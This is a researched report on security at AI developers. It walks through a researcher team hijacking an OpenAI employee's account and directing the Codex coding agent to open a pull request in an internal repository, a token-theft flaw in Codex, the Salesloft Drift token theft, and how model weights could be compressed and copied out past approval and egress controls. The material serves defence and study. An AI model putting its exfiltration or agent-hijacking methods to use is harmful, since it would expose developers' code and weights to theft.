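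Short token lifetimes protect against leaks that nobody notices. Microsoft now recommends that storage tokens last an hour or less, and programs can request new ones automatically. That does not work for a public download link, which has to last for months, and someone may extend a short limit, as happened in 2021. For files that outsiders need, Wiz recommends a separate storage account that holds nothing else, so that even a token with far too much access cannot open private files.

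## Authorised break-in tests through connected apps and coding agents

Staff also grant access deliberately by connecting one online service to another. A researcher may let ChatGPT read her code, messages and calendar, and anyone who takes over her ChatGPT account can use those connections. In July 2026, the security startup Hacktron used such a connection to reach an internal code repository at OpenAI. Other researchers had already found a way to take GitHub tokens from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads code, edits it and proposes changes when a user gives it a task. Both teams reported their findings to OpenAI. Criminals had used the same kind of access in August 2025, after stealing the tokens that a sales chatbot held for its customers.

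### How delegated access works

Suppose the researcher wants Codex to work on code stored at GitHub. She clicks a button to connect the two, and her browser opens a GitHub page listing the permissions Codex would receive. If she agrees, GitHub issues a token to OpenAI, usually under a standard called OAuth. OpenAI stores the token and attaches it to later requests to GitHub. She never gives OpenAI her GitHub password, and she can withdraw the permission without changing her password.

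Many services issue an access token that expires within hours and a refresh token that the app can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A connection can therefore keep working for months after she set it up. GitHub may have required her hardware key that day, but it does not require the key each time the app sends a request.

An intruder who steals the researcher's ChatGPT session can type a request into ChatGPT, and OpenAI's systems will carry it out using the stored tokens, which the intruder never needs to see. GitHub receives the request from an app that the researcher approved.

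Testers can work out how far an intruder could get by drawing each account as a point, with an arrow from one account to another wherever someone who controls the first can act in the second. An intruder who controls one account can reach every account the arrows lead to from there. If ChatGPT has arrows to GitHub, Slack and email, a new arrow into ChatGPT from a poorly protected service puts all three within reach of anyone who breaks into that service.

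Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack calls this problem "authorization sprawl". He explains that groups such as Scattered Spider use the access that the people they impersonate already have, so they have less need to write malware or break into individual machines (Krebs on Security, 2025).

### What a token should open

A well-designed token has a scope, which is the list of actions it allows. A calendar app's token might allow it to read appointments but not send email. The token also has an audience, which is the service the identity provider issued it for.

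When a service receives a token, it should check that the token is genuine and unexpired, that its scope covers the request, and that its audience is correct. The service should refuse a token that the identity provider issued for a different service, even if the token is genuine and belongs to a real user.

The audience check matters because every service that accepts a login receives a token from its users. For example, a public discussion forum might let people sign in with a company account. If the forum's tokens work only there, someone who breaks into it can impersonate people only on the forum, but if other services accept the tokens, the intruder can impersonate the same people on those services too. The company's accounts are then only as secure as the least secure site that uses its login.

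### Hacktron's test at OpenAI

OpenAI's community forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and users can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), its researchers suspected that this login could lead from the forum into OpenAI's other services.

They began on 23 July by examining how the forum software handled uploaded images and found a flaw that let them run their own code on the forum's server. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released the next evening, produced a working attack after an earlier Claude model had failed to produce a reliable one.

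The rest happened on Saturday, 25 July.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron gains control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | It reports the problem through OpenAI's bug-bounty programme |
| 13:30–15:30 | It takes over an employee's account, proposes a change to internal code, updates its report and stops |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix, about 14 hours after the first report |

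The forum's server held its users' login tokens. To the researchers' surprise, these tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The researchers could take over the accounts without the owners clicking anything or typing a password.

One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposal to change code that others can review before accepting it. The change would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to two social media accounts to a documentation file. Nobody at OpenAI accepted it. The test took less than 72 hours, from the first look at the forum to reaching the internal repository.

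It is unclear from the published accounts which check failed. Hacktron blames a misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on, and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that OpenAI had not properly isolated forum sessions from its other services. This would fit a missing audience check. OpenAI said it "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens", which suggests that the tokens' scope was also too broad. It also revoked the affected tokens and sessions. According to Hacktron, a break-in at any service using OpenAI's login, not just Discourse, would have given the same access.

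OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI had explicitly excluded the forum from its bug-bounty programme, and said the payment was for the flaw on its own side, not the actions against Discourse. The test was therefore authorised only in part. Hacktron took over the employee's account at least three and a half hours after its first report, to demonstrate what the flaw made possible.

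### What the researchers read

The people involved describe the access to OpenAI's code differently.

| Who | Their account | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktron | The team proposed a change without accessing internal code, then stopped | Its own record of the test |
| OpenAI | There were "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes | Its review of GitHub activity |
| People familiar with OpenAI's systems, quoted by Mint | The repository holds algorithmic secrets but is not thought to hold model weights | Knowledge of how OpenAI stores its code |

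Hacktron and OpenAI may both be right. A coding agent usually has to find and read a file and the material around it before proposing a change. GitHub would record those reads under the employee's connection even if no researcher saw the contents. Metadata, such as file names and the titles of proposed changes, can also appear in the agent's replies. But OpenAI has not said how many reads it counts as "limited", and outsiders cannot check either account.

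Mint reports that the researchers could read files in the repository through ChatGPT. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the team could have read users' conversations with ChatGPT. Some employees had connected their accounts to internal email. Reports on the test mention no attempt to use these connections.

The statement about weights is cautious and comes from unnamed people, but it is plausible, since developers normally store weights apart from code. Losing the code would still be serious, because such a repository contains the kind of training methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote their framework to protect.

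### Evidence from a successful test

Hacktron proved that a working path existed from a public forum to OpenAI's internal code on 25 July 2026. Expert estimates and scans that count leaked keys cannot establish this about a particular company. Hacktron also tested OpenAI's real defences, whereas RAND's scores describe those of the average company.

The test was similar in time and cost to an operation by OC2, RAND's class for a single capable professional. Three researchers spent less than three days testing OpenAI. Their wider two-month project, which covered several companies, cost under $3,000 in AI model fees, excluding their wages. The researchers were probably more skilled than RAND had in mind for OC2.

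Hacktron chose OpenAI's forum because it expected the login to be weak, and security firms rarely publish tests that fail. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems in October, also through other companies' software, came from a similarly selective process. The two cases suggest that suppliers are a promising place to look, but they don't show what share of attempts through suppliers would work.

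The test also doesn't show whether anyone else had used the path. Hacktron writes that until the fix, any user or OpenAI employee who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT account, but it doesn't say when the weakness first appeared. OpenAI's statement to the press doesn't mention earlier misuse. Across the wider project, Hacktron knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed its tests, so a lack of reports from other companies would not be very reassuring.

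It is also unknown how much further an intruder could have gone after the point where the researchers stopped. The repository might have contained keys to other systems, as internal repositories often do, but OpenAI's monitoring might have caught an intruder who started searching for them. The researchers also did not test OpenAI's code review, because they openly labelled their proposal. A reviewer would have more trouble spotting a harmful change disguised as routine work and submitted from a trusted colleague's account.

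CBS News infers that if a small company can hack OpenAI in a few days, an enemy state could probably do the same, possibly faster. That inference is reasonable for the steps Hacktron completed, but it does not follow that Hacktron or a state could reach the model weights, because nobody tried to in this test.

OpenAI's later audit suggests that the company had other problems besides the forum. After this test and the attack on Hugging Face, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues", but Mint does not report what these were.

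### GitHub tokens in Codex

BeyondTrust, which sells identity and access security, had found a different weakness in Codex seven months earlier. When Codex starts a task, it copies the user's repository into a temporary workspace and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived token. BeyondTrust's researchers found that an attacker could steal this token, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The attacker could then have reached any code the user had opened to Codex, which could include many repositories in companies that gave Codex broad permissions.

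Someone with access to a shared repository could also have attacked other people working in it. This matters most for open-source projects, where contributors come from different organisations. The flaw also affected Codex's command-line version, which stores login credentials on the programmer's own computer.

According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*, the GitHub token expired quickly, but the researchers automated both its theft and its use. Its short lifetime therefore gave little protection.

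BeyondTrust reported the flaw to OpenAI in late December 2025 and published its findings on 30 March 2026, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw. OpenAI also reduced what the tokens could do and how long they lasted. Neither press account mentions any victims or a test against OpenAI's own repositories. The flaw put Codex users in general at risk, presumably including OpenAI's staff.

The two Codex cases need different defences. BeyondTrust took the token out of the agent, so giving the token fewer permissions would have limited what BeyondTrust could do with it. Hacktron didn't need the token, because it controlled the account and could have Codex use the connection on its behalf. Shorter token lifetimes would hardly have hindered Hacktron, since each new task could bring a new token. Stopping it would have required protecting the ChatGPT login better, or asking the employee for a fresh security-key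 touch before Codex opened internal code. The security-key check would not suit agents that run while their users are away.

### The Salesloft Drift theft, August 2025

Salesloft sells software to sales departments. Its chatbot, Drift, talks to visitors on a company's website and records potential customers in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. To do this, Drift holds tokens for the company's Salesforce account, and often for its email and other services.

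Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott. The thieves then used Drift's access to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between at least 8 and 18 August. In Google's advisory on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce accepted the connection because the customers had approved it.

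The attackers then searched the stolen data for cloud access keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. Larsen and colleagues believe that this was the main purpose of the theft. Customer-support records often contain such secrets, as the files stolen from Okta in 2023 did. The Drift theft therefore provides some evidence that attackers who continue past the point where Hacktron stopped look for credentials that open the next system. The number of these credentials that worked is not public.

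Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. In an alert that day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, Krebs on Security reports. On 26 August, Google relayed Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google withdrew that reassurance and advised customers to treat every token held by Drift as stolen. The attackers had used some of these tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

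The limits on those email tokens worked. Larsen and colleagues write that the attackers could open only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Most of the damage came from connections to shared databases, where a single approval can give access to the records of thousands of people.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. SecurityWeek later made the stronger claim that the theft had led to compromises at more than 700. Either way, one break-in at a supplier exposed far more companies than an attacker could easily have phished one by one.

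Krebs on Security lists OpenAI among the services whose tokens the attackers obtained, along with Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's cloud storage and Microsoft Azure. The OpenAI tokens presumably belonged to Salesloft customers who used OpenAI's models, so their theft is not evidence that anyone entered OpenAI's network.

Google, a leading AI developer, lost control of one of its corporate Salesforce databases that summer in a separate campaign. Callers persuaded employees of several companies to connect a malicious app to Salesforce. This can work even on people who use hardware keys, because they log in to the genuine site and then approve the malicious app. Companies can defend against it by letting only administrators approve new connections, though this slows down staff trying harmless tools.

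### One large repository or many

Hacktron could reach so much code through one account because OpenAI keeps much of it in a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. A former employee described this "giant monorepo", written mostly in Python, in a 2025 account quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI.

Monorepos let an engineer who changes a shared component find every program that uses it and update them together. Coding agents also work better when they can search all the relevant code. The security drawback is that someone who takes over one account may be able to read everything. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, quotes the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who calls monorepos a "monolithic target". Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, thinks they are not dangerous in themselves but concentrate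 the risk.

On GitHub, a company can limit an app to certain repositories, or let it read code without changing it, but it cannot hide one folder of a repository from someone who can read the rest. GitHub can also require colleagues to approve changes before they take effect. This would help stop an intruder from adding harmful code to a product, but it would not stop the intruder from copying the company's code.

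Splitting the code only helps if the company also limits who can open each part. Suppose it divides its code equally among 20 repositories. If an engineer has access to three, a thief who steals her account gets 15% of the code. If managers add her to repositories whenever someone asks and she ends up with access to 15, the thief gets 75%, and the split has still made changes across projects harder.

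Avakian advises security teams to start with the credential an agent uses instead of the agent itself, and to find out whose identity it represents and what it can actually read, change and reach. Where possible, he would give each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, so that it does not inherit all of its user's access. Hacktron would have been more limited if the employee's Codex had been able to open only one project's code.

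He also recommends separate repositories for code that belongs behind different security boundaries. For an AI developer, training methods are an obvious candidate. An engineer working on a chatbot's phone app could then use an agent to search all the product code, but an attacker who took over her account couldn't use it to read how the company trains its models.

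## How far a stolen researcher's login reaches toward model weights

Hacktron's researchers stopped at a proposed change to OpenAI's code, so their test did not show whether the same employee's account could have led to a model's weights. To steal the weights, an intruder would have to move from the employee's everyday accounts to the storage that holds checkpoints, then send terabytes of data out of the network before anyone cut the connection. Developers can put a different control at each of these steps.

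### Five steps from email to a copied model

The path from a stolen login to model weights runs through office applications, source code, the research cluster and checkpoint storage, and ends with copying the files out. Almost all the public evidence of controls along this path comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI described its research infrastructure in 2024 and reported changes to it in August 2026. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic wrote the standard itself.

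| Step | Credential the intruder needs | Control that can stop it | Public evidence of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office applications | A single sign-on login, or a session token for one service | Hardware keys and device-bound sessions | Thin; outsiders read staff messages at OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Source code | A repository token, or an account with a connected app | Narrow permissions, and a second person's approval of changes | OpenAI, 2024: more than one approval for code it deploys |
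| Research cluster | A company login with a role on the cluster | Roles with few rights, and barriers between projects | OpenAI, 2024 and 2026: access by role, fewer standing privileges |
| Checkpoint storage | A role or service account that can read the files | Two-party authorisation | Anthropic, 2025: two-party authorisation; OpenAI, 2024: separate approval |
| Bulk copying out | Usually nothing more, but a network route to the outside | Egress limit | Anthropic, 2025: "preliminary" limits |

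An intruder who finds a key to checkpoint storage on a laptop can reach the model weights without going through the office applications or the code, provided the storage accepts connections from where they are.

An intruder who reaches only the office applications may still find valuable algorithmic insights in messages and documents. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind on algorithms would need about eight times as much computing to build an equally good model. The intruder may also learn from the messages and documents which colleagues can approve access to weights.

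Source code matters to a thief of model weights mainly because a program the thief alters may run with access rights the thief lacks. For SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve every update to sensitive code, but warns that this rule fails if the software lets a programmer force a change through or edit the files directly. OpenAI's approval rule covers code the company deploys, but researchers presumably also run experimental code that nobody has reviewed.

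The cluster is the first place where a researcher's ordinary access brings an intruder close to the weights. Even at SL2, RAND recommends allowing access to sensitive assets only from the internal network or through a virtual private network. It also recommends requiring the hardware key again for each sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about 60 seconds after the last check. That stops a thief who has only a copied session token, but perhaps not an intruder who controls the researcher's laptop and can exploit one of the many times a day she touches the key for her own work.

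### Why research work widens the reach

Clusters are hard to divide because researchers run jobs on the same machines, reuse each other's data and start new experiments from each other's checkpoints. A weakness in a shared machine can expose other people's work to anyone who can run a program on it.

RAND lists several such weaknesses. Many leading AI companies use a program called Ray to spread work across machines, and attackers have exploited flaws in it to compromise models, reach sensitive data and mine cryptocurrency. A flaw in graphics processors, disclosed in January 2024, let one program read another's private memory, which might include model weights. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the control panels of their Kubernetes clusters open to the internet without a password. The processor flaw is the most relevant to a stolen login, because only someone who can already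 run a program on the machine can exploit it, and a researcher's account allows that.

A job that runs under a service account can have more rights than the person who started it. If all jobs run under the same service account, that account needs every right that any of them needs. Suppose 200 researchers run their jobs under one account that can read the checkpoints of 30 projects. Each researcher's own role may cover only one project, but a thief who stole any of their logins could start a job that reads the checkpoints of all 30.

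Notebooks create a similar problem among colleagues. A key that someone printed while debugging can stay in the file. Researchers also run notebooks that others have written. RAND gives the example of Google Colab, a service for running notebooks, where malicious code in a shared notebook could reach the Google Drive files of anyone who ran it. An intruder who could edit a team's notebooks might therefore be able to run code under accounts with more rights than the stolen one.

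Credentials left on an ordinary machine can give an intruder access to the rest of the network. In an attack on the Sands casino company, the intruders entered through a poorly protected test server and took a senior systems engineer's credentials, which they used to compromise the rest of the network. Research clusters contain many machines that people set up for one experiment and have little reason to secure like production servers.

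Coding agents may further extend what a stolen login can reach. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models an AI developer whose internal agents can use some of the company's systems, and whose latest model occasionally gets access to fairly sensitive resources for its tasks. In this scenario, the access can grow over time. If an agent has rights that the researcher lacks, an intruder in her account could try to use them through the agent.

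### Forgotten copies of checkpoints

The easiest way to reach the weights may be through a copy kept outside the main storage. RAND includes additional, less secure copies among its 38 attack vectors. A research team may make a local copy that the security staff don't know about, or a backup may sit on a system with weaker protection. Other copies survive by accident, such as checkpoints left over from training or a temporary copy that a researcher meant to delete, and sometimes nobody knows they exist.

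RAND's examples come from outside AI. Attackers took Uber user data from database backups in a less secure environment that the company did not use for its live service. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal records of 17.5 million people. The protection on the main database did not prevent either theft.

A training run that lasts 90 days and saves its state four times a day writes 360 checkpoints. If staff correctly delete or lock away 99% of them, three or four remain exposed. A checkpoint from the first week would be of little use to a thief, but one from the last week might be nearly as good as the finished model.

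At SL2, RAND would have a developer either prevent staff from making unauthorized copies of the weights or regularly search the network for them. A search finds files that look like weights, so a copy that someone has renamed, split or converted to another format would be harder to spot. At SL3, weights may be stored only in a few centrally managed locations, and researchers cannot make another copy themselves.

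### How many people can read the weights

For SL3, RAND suggests three caps on staff access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, under a strict limit on how much data comes back.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies.

These recommendations do not show how many people have access to the weights at any company. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many should. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

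Phishing figures suggest why the number of people with access matters. If 4% of emails led to a dangerous action, as in the trial by Lain and colleagues, and people acted independently, one email to each of 100 people would have a 98% chance of catching at least one of them. The chance would be 87% with 50 people and 56% with 20. Hardware keys would stop most of those mistakes from giving an attacker a login, but even in a group of 20, someone will probably make a mistake eventually.

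The cap matters less if most people with access cannot read the files. RAND would have all authorised users at SL3 work through software that makes copying difficult. For example, a researcher adapting a model could send data through it and receive the results without being able to open the weights. RAND warns that this software needs careful design, because someone could copy the model by repeatedly calling a function that returns even one weight at a time.

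These rules limit how staff can work. RAND notes that many existing practices, including the use of popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, require full access to the weights and would break the rules. A developer could let a small team keep using such software on an isolated network, in a room where no one may bring storage devices in or out. That suits a few specialists, but RAND expects it to cost more and to be harder to extend to a larger staff.

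### Two-party authorisation

Two-party authorisation requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists it, for access to model weights, among more than 100 security controls. A stolen login gives an intruder only one person's identity, so they can request the weights but cannot approve the request.

Requiring a colleague's approval protects less when more people can give it, because an intruder has more accounts to try. Suppose the intruder has a 5% chance of taking over any particular colleague's account. If the request must go to one named person, the intruder has a 5% chance of being able to approve it. If any of 20 colleagues can approve it, that chance rises to 64%. A large pool of approvers does save researchers time when someone is on holiday.

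The intruder can also send a request from the researcher's account and hope the colleague approves it by mistake, without taking over the colleague's account. The request may name a real project that the intruder has read about in the company chat. An approver who handles several such requests a day, nearly all of them genuine, will tend to say yes. Calling the researcher would expose the fraud but takes a few minutes each time.

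If approval covers a project for a year, a thief who steals the account in the second month gets up to eleven months of access. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody therefore has persistent access, and sensitive actions go through a security review that may delay them considerably. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each full copy of the weights, for example one made to set up a new data centre.

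An automated job that reads a checkpoint overnight can't wait for a colleague's approval, so its service account needs approval in advance. An intruder who can start or alter such a job may therefore never need a colleague to approve the access. The "break glass" accounts that RAND's experts described, which some staff keep for emergencies, bypass the approval requirement by design.

### Egress limits and the time a theft takes

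An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit therefore works as well against an intruder with a valid login as against one who exploits a software flaw.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, copying it takes about 4.4 hours. At one megabyte per second, less than the traffic of two high-definition video streams, copying it takes about 23 days. RAND's example of a limited server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so the same copy would take about 570 years.

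Thieves do not have to copy the weights at full precision, however. RAND notes that models work decently with only four bits per parameter, a quarter of the size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reported that an attacker could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. The table applies these ratios to the 2-terabyte model.

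| Version of the model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days | 570 years |
| Four bits per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 5.8 days | 140 years |
| 16 times smaller | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 35 hours | 36 years |
| 100 times smaller | 20 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 5.7 years |

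The evidence for the smaller sizes is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The main result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the one in the example. The model was compressed about 14-fold, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then given some further training to repair the damage. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed roughly tenfold, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although that model received only a twentieth as much repair training.

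The figure of 100 or more is a projection. Brown and colleagues found that larger models seemed to lose less accuracy in their weights when compressed, and inferred that a 70-billion-parameter model might be compressed 160-fold. They did not fully test how well that model would work afterwards. If the trend holds for models with a trillion parameters, their estimate could be too low, but nobody has published a test at that size.

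Their time estimates also depend on how much data the servers normally send. They imagined an attacker who has already taken over a public-facing server but can use only a small part of its ordinary traffic. On their assumptions, a 3.6-terabyte text-only model would take more than 16 years to copy in full, or about six months at one thirty-second of its size. If every user also received one image a day, those times would fall to about four months and under four days. A developer can therefore slow a thief by keeping the machines that hold the weights separate from those that send out pictures, sound and video.

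Compression also carries a risk for the thief, because it uses computing power on the developer's own machines and might set off an alarm for unusual computing before any data moved. The paper's estimates leave out this computing power.

### Setting the limit for researchers

A researcher who studies a model needs logs, charts and test results from it, so a limit of zero on the data she can copy out would stop her work. As one option, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a cap of perhaps 50 such accounts. A thief with one stolen account would need about 167 years to copy a 2-terabyte model, and a thief with all 50 would need 40 months.

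RAND advises developers to leave a large margin by assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, since four-bit copies work and, in some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Brown and colleagues have already measured a reduction of more than tenfold on their smallest model. If the hundredfold figure is right, one account would need 20 months and 50 accounts would need 12 days. A limit chosen in 2024 may therefore be too loose now.

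The experts consulted for RAND's study argued heatedly over egress limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The dispute probably depends in part on which traffic people have in mind. Text is small and compresses well, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that a very capable model could answer only short, data-limited questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply to the user. That could work for a chatbot, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to see what happens inside the strong model.

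Developers also have to send finished models, terabytes at a time, to the data centres that serve customers. The approved route for these transfers needs an exemption from any limit on outbound transfer speed, so whoever controls the route can send out a model at full speed. A limit also covers only the systems behind it, and a stray checkpoint may sit on a machine elsewhere in the company that has an ordinary internet connection.

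Anthropic called its own egress controls "preliminary" in 2025. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected its limits on outbound bandwidth to eventually be so low that even a thief who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems could hardly finish before being detected. It also said that setting limits required staff to work out which data normally leaves its systems, which helped them detect and respond to intrusions.

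### What developers claim and who checks it

These descriptions come from the companies themselves, which may change the measures. Anthropic wrote that it might switch off its ASL-3 measures if a model did not need them, and that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". It designed them to stop attackers without state backing, and that limit remained in its August 2026 risk report. OpenAI's cuts to shared services and standing privileges would reduce what an attacker can reach with a researcher's stolen account, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

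Other developers have said less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), some commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Even published commitments can be too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety plans. One developer had promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", with access controls modelled on RAND's recommendations. It scored 0% for quantitative security thresholds because it had set none. The promise would also take effect only "if and when" the developer's models showed certain dangerous abilities. An auditor could check a numerical limit, such as the most data that may leave the weight storage in a day.

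Unlike voluntary promises, the EU's AI Act legally obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The accompanying Code of Practice expects access controls, protection against insiders, independent testing and simulated attacks. The Code also covers a model until the provider publishes or securely deletes it, which would include forgotten checkpoints. Independent tests would be better evidence than a company's own list of controls, if the results became public.

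Outsiders can currently draw only on the security assessments that the Financial Times reported and the few authorised break-ins whose results are public. None of those break-ins tried to copy weights, so the controls that matter most, those on checkpoint storage and bulk copying, have had the least public testing.

### Would a stolen login be enough?

Where the controls work as described, a researcher's stolen login should not be enough to copy the weights. The thief can read her messages and much of her team's code, and can start jobs on the cluster. Reading the weights requires a colleague's approval, and perhaps a touch of a hardware key that the thief does not have. If the thief gets past both, the software may still return only results, not the weight files. If it does return the files, the egress limit means copying them takes weeks or years, during which an alarm could go off or the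 researcher could notice something odd about her account.

RAND's security levels call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an intruder has a 20% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 4% with two layers and 0.16% with four. The limited public record is consistent with this. Outsiders with access to staff accounts or internal messages at OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have reached weights.

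The opposing argument is that the layers of defense in real networks are not independent. One administrator's account may control the approval system, the storage and the rules for outbound traffic, so taking it over defeats three controls at once. An intruder can gain that level of control through privilege escalation, which means gaining rights the stolen account was never given. RAND says that software flaws that allow this regularly undermine access controls, and it gives expanding access one of its highest scores for criminal groups.

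The risk from exceptions also adds up. If a developer has 30 exceptions of the kind OpenAI allows for research, and each has an independent 3% chance of giving an intruder a way through, there is a 60% chance that at least one does. The security team has to find them all because an intruder needs only one. RAND makes the same point about stray copies, which allow a theft even if the rest of the security is comprehensive.

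A forgotten copy is the most serious of these weaknesses because it can sit outside both of the controls designed for weights. Nobody has to approve access to a file outside protected storage, and the machine that holds it may have no egress limit. A thief who escalates privileges instead still has to move terabytes through a monitored route. A developer that cannot list every copy of its best model should put little trust in the controls on the copies it knows about.

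How far a stolen login reaches depends on the thief. A criminal who bought a session token and wants quick money will probably stop at the approval request, and may not know what a checkpoint is worth. A group with months to look around can search for old copies of the weights and service accounts with broad access, and can wait for a colleague to approve a request. The information Anthropic and OpenAI have published suggests that the criminal would likely fail at their companies, but it does not rule out the group reaching the weights, and Anthropic does not claim to have ruled that out.

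### A researcher, an infrastructure engineer and an office employee

How far a stolen login reaches depends on whose it is. The public descriptions do not give any employee's permissions, so what follows is inferred from how the controls work.

A researcher's login covers the office applications, her team's code and the cluster. Whether it also gives a thief access to valuable weights depends on her project. If she works on small experimental models, she may have free access to their checkpoints, which are worth little to a thief. RAND's recommendations for research focus on work with large trained models, so a company that follows them could reasonably protect small models less. If she adapts the company's best model, her role may already include access to its weights, and the approval rule and the limits on output are then the main remaining barriers.

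An infrastructure engineer can be a more useful victim than a researcher, although he may never work on a model. He maintains the cluster, storage or build systems, and his job may include creating credentials, as the CircleCI engineer's did. He may also be able to edit the settings that enforce the approval rule and the egress limit. RAND counts changes to such settings as sensitive interactions, which need a second approver at SL3. If a developer applies that rule to the weights but not to the settings, the engineer's login can give an attacker access to both.

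Developers have far fewer infrastructure engineers than researchers, so they can impose stricter rules on them. The lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives its privileged accounts shorter sessions and restricts where they can connect from, so a stolen session would expire sooner and might not work from the thief's location. The lab does not try to withstand sophisticated insiders or states, and it would struggle to stop an infrastructure engineer who turned against the company.

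An office employee, such as a recruiter, usually has no role on the cluster and no account in the code repository. A thief with her login would need other credentials for the code, the cluster and the weights, and would have to find them in messages and shared documents or trick colleagues into providing them. Her account makes colleagues easier to trick, because a message from it is more convincing than one from outside. A recruiter also knows who works on what, and strangers expect to hear from her.

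Some office staff are an exception. A lawyer with a "break glass" (emergency access) account could reach the weights more easily than most researchers. The company has to find these accounts by checking what each one can open, because job titles don't reveal them.

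## Detecting intruders who use valid credentials

Approval rules and egress limits slow a thief down, which helps only if someone notices the thief in the meantime. An intruder with a real employee's login is hard to notice because they may never install malware, and the employee is allowed to do everything the intruder does, such as opening a document, starting a job or reading a repository. The security team has to recognise the intruder from patterns in the account's activity, such as where it logs in from, the order of its actions and how much it reads.

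### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company records a million logins a day and its detection software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The security team gets 1,000 false alarms a day. If one intruder arrives each month, the team gets about 30,000 false alarms per intruder. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

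If intruders make a share *b* of all logins, and the software flags a share *d* of their logins and *f* of everyone else's, the chance that a flagged login is an intruder's is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Because *b* is tiny, reducing *f* raises this chance far more than increasing *d* does. Catching every intruder instead of half of them doubles it, while raising a hundredth as many false alarms increases it about a hundredfold. To raise only one false alarm per intruder in the example, the software could wrongly flag just one login in 30 million.

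Defenders have one advantage because an intruder who explores a network logs in many times. If the software has a 30% chance of flagging each login, independently, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of ten. In practice the chance is lower, because an intruder who looks ordinary at one login, for example by connecting from the right city, tends to look ordinary at the others.

### What can give an intruder away

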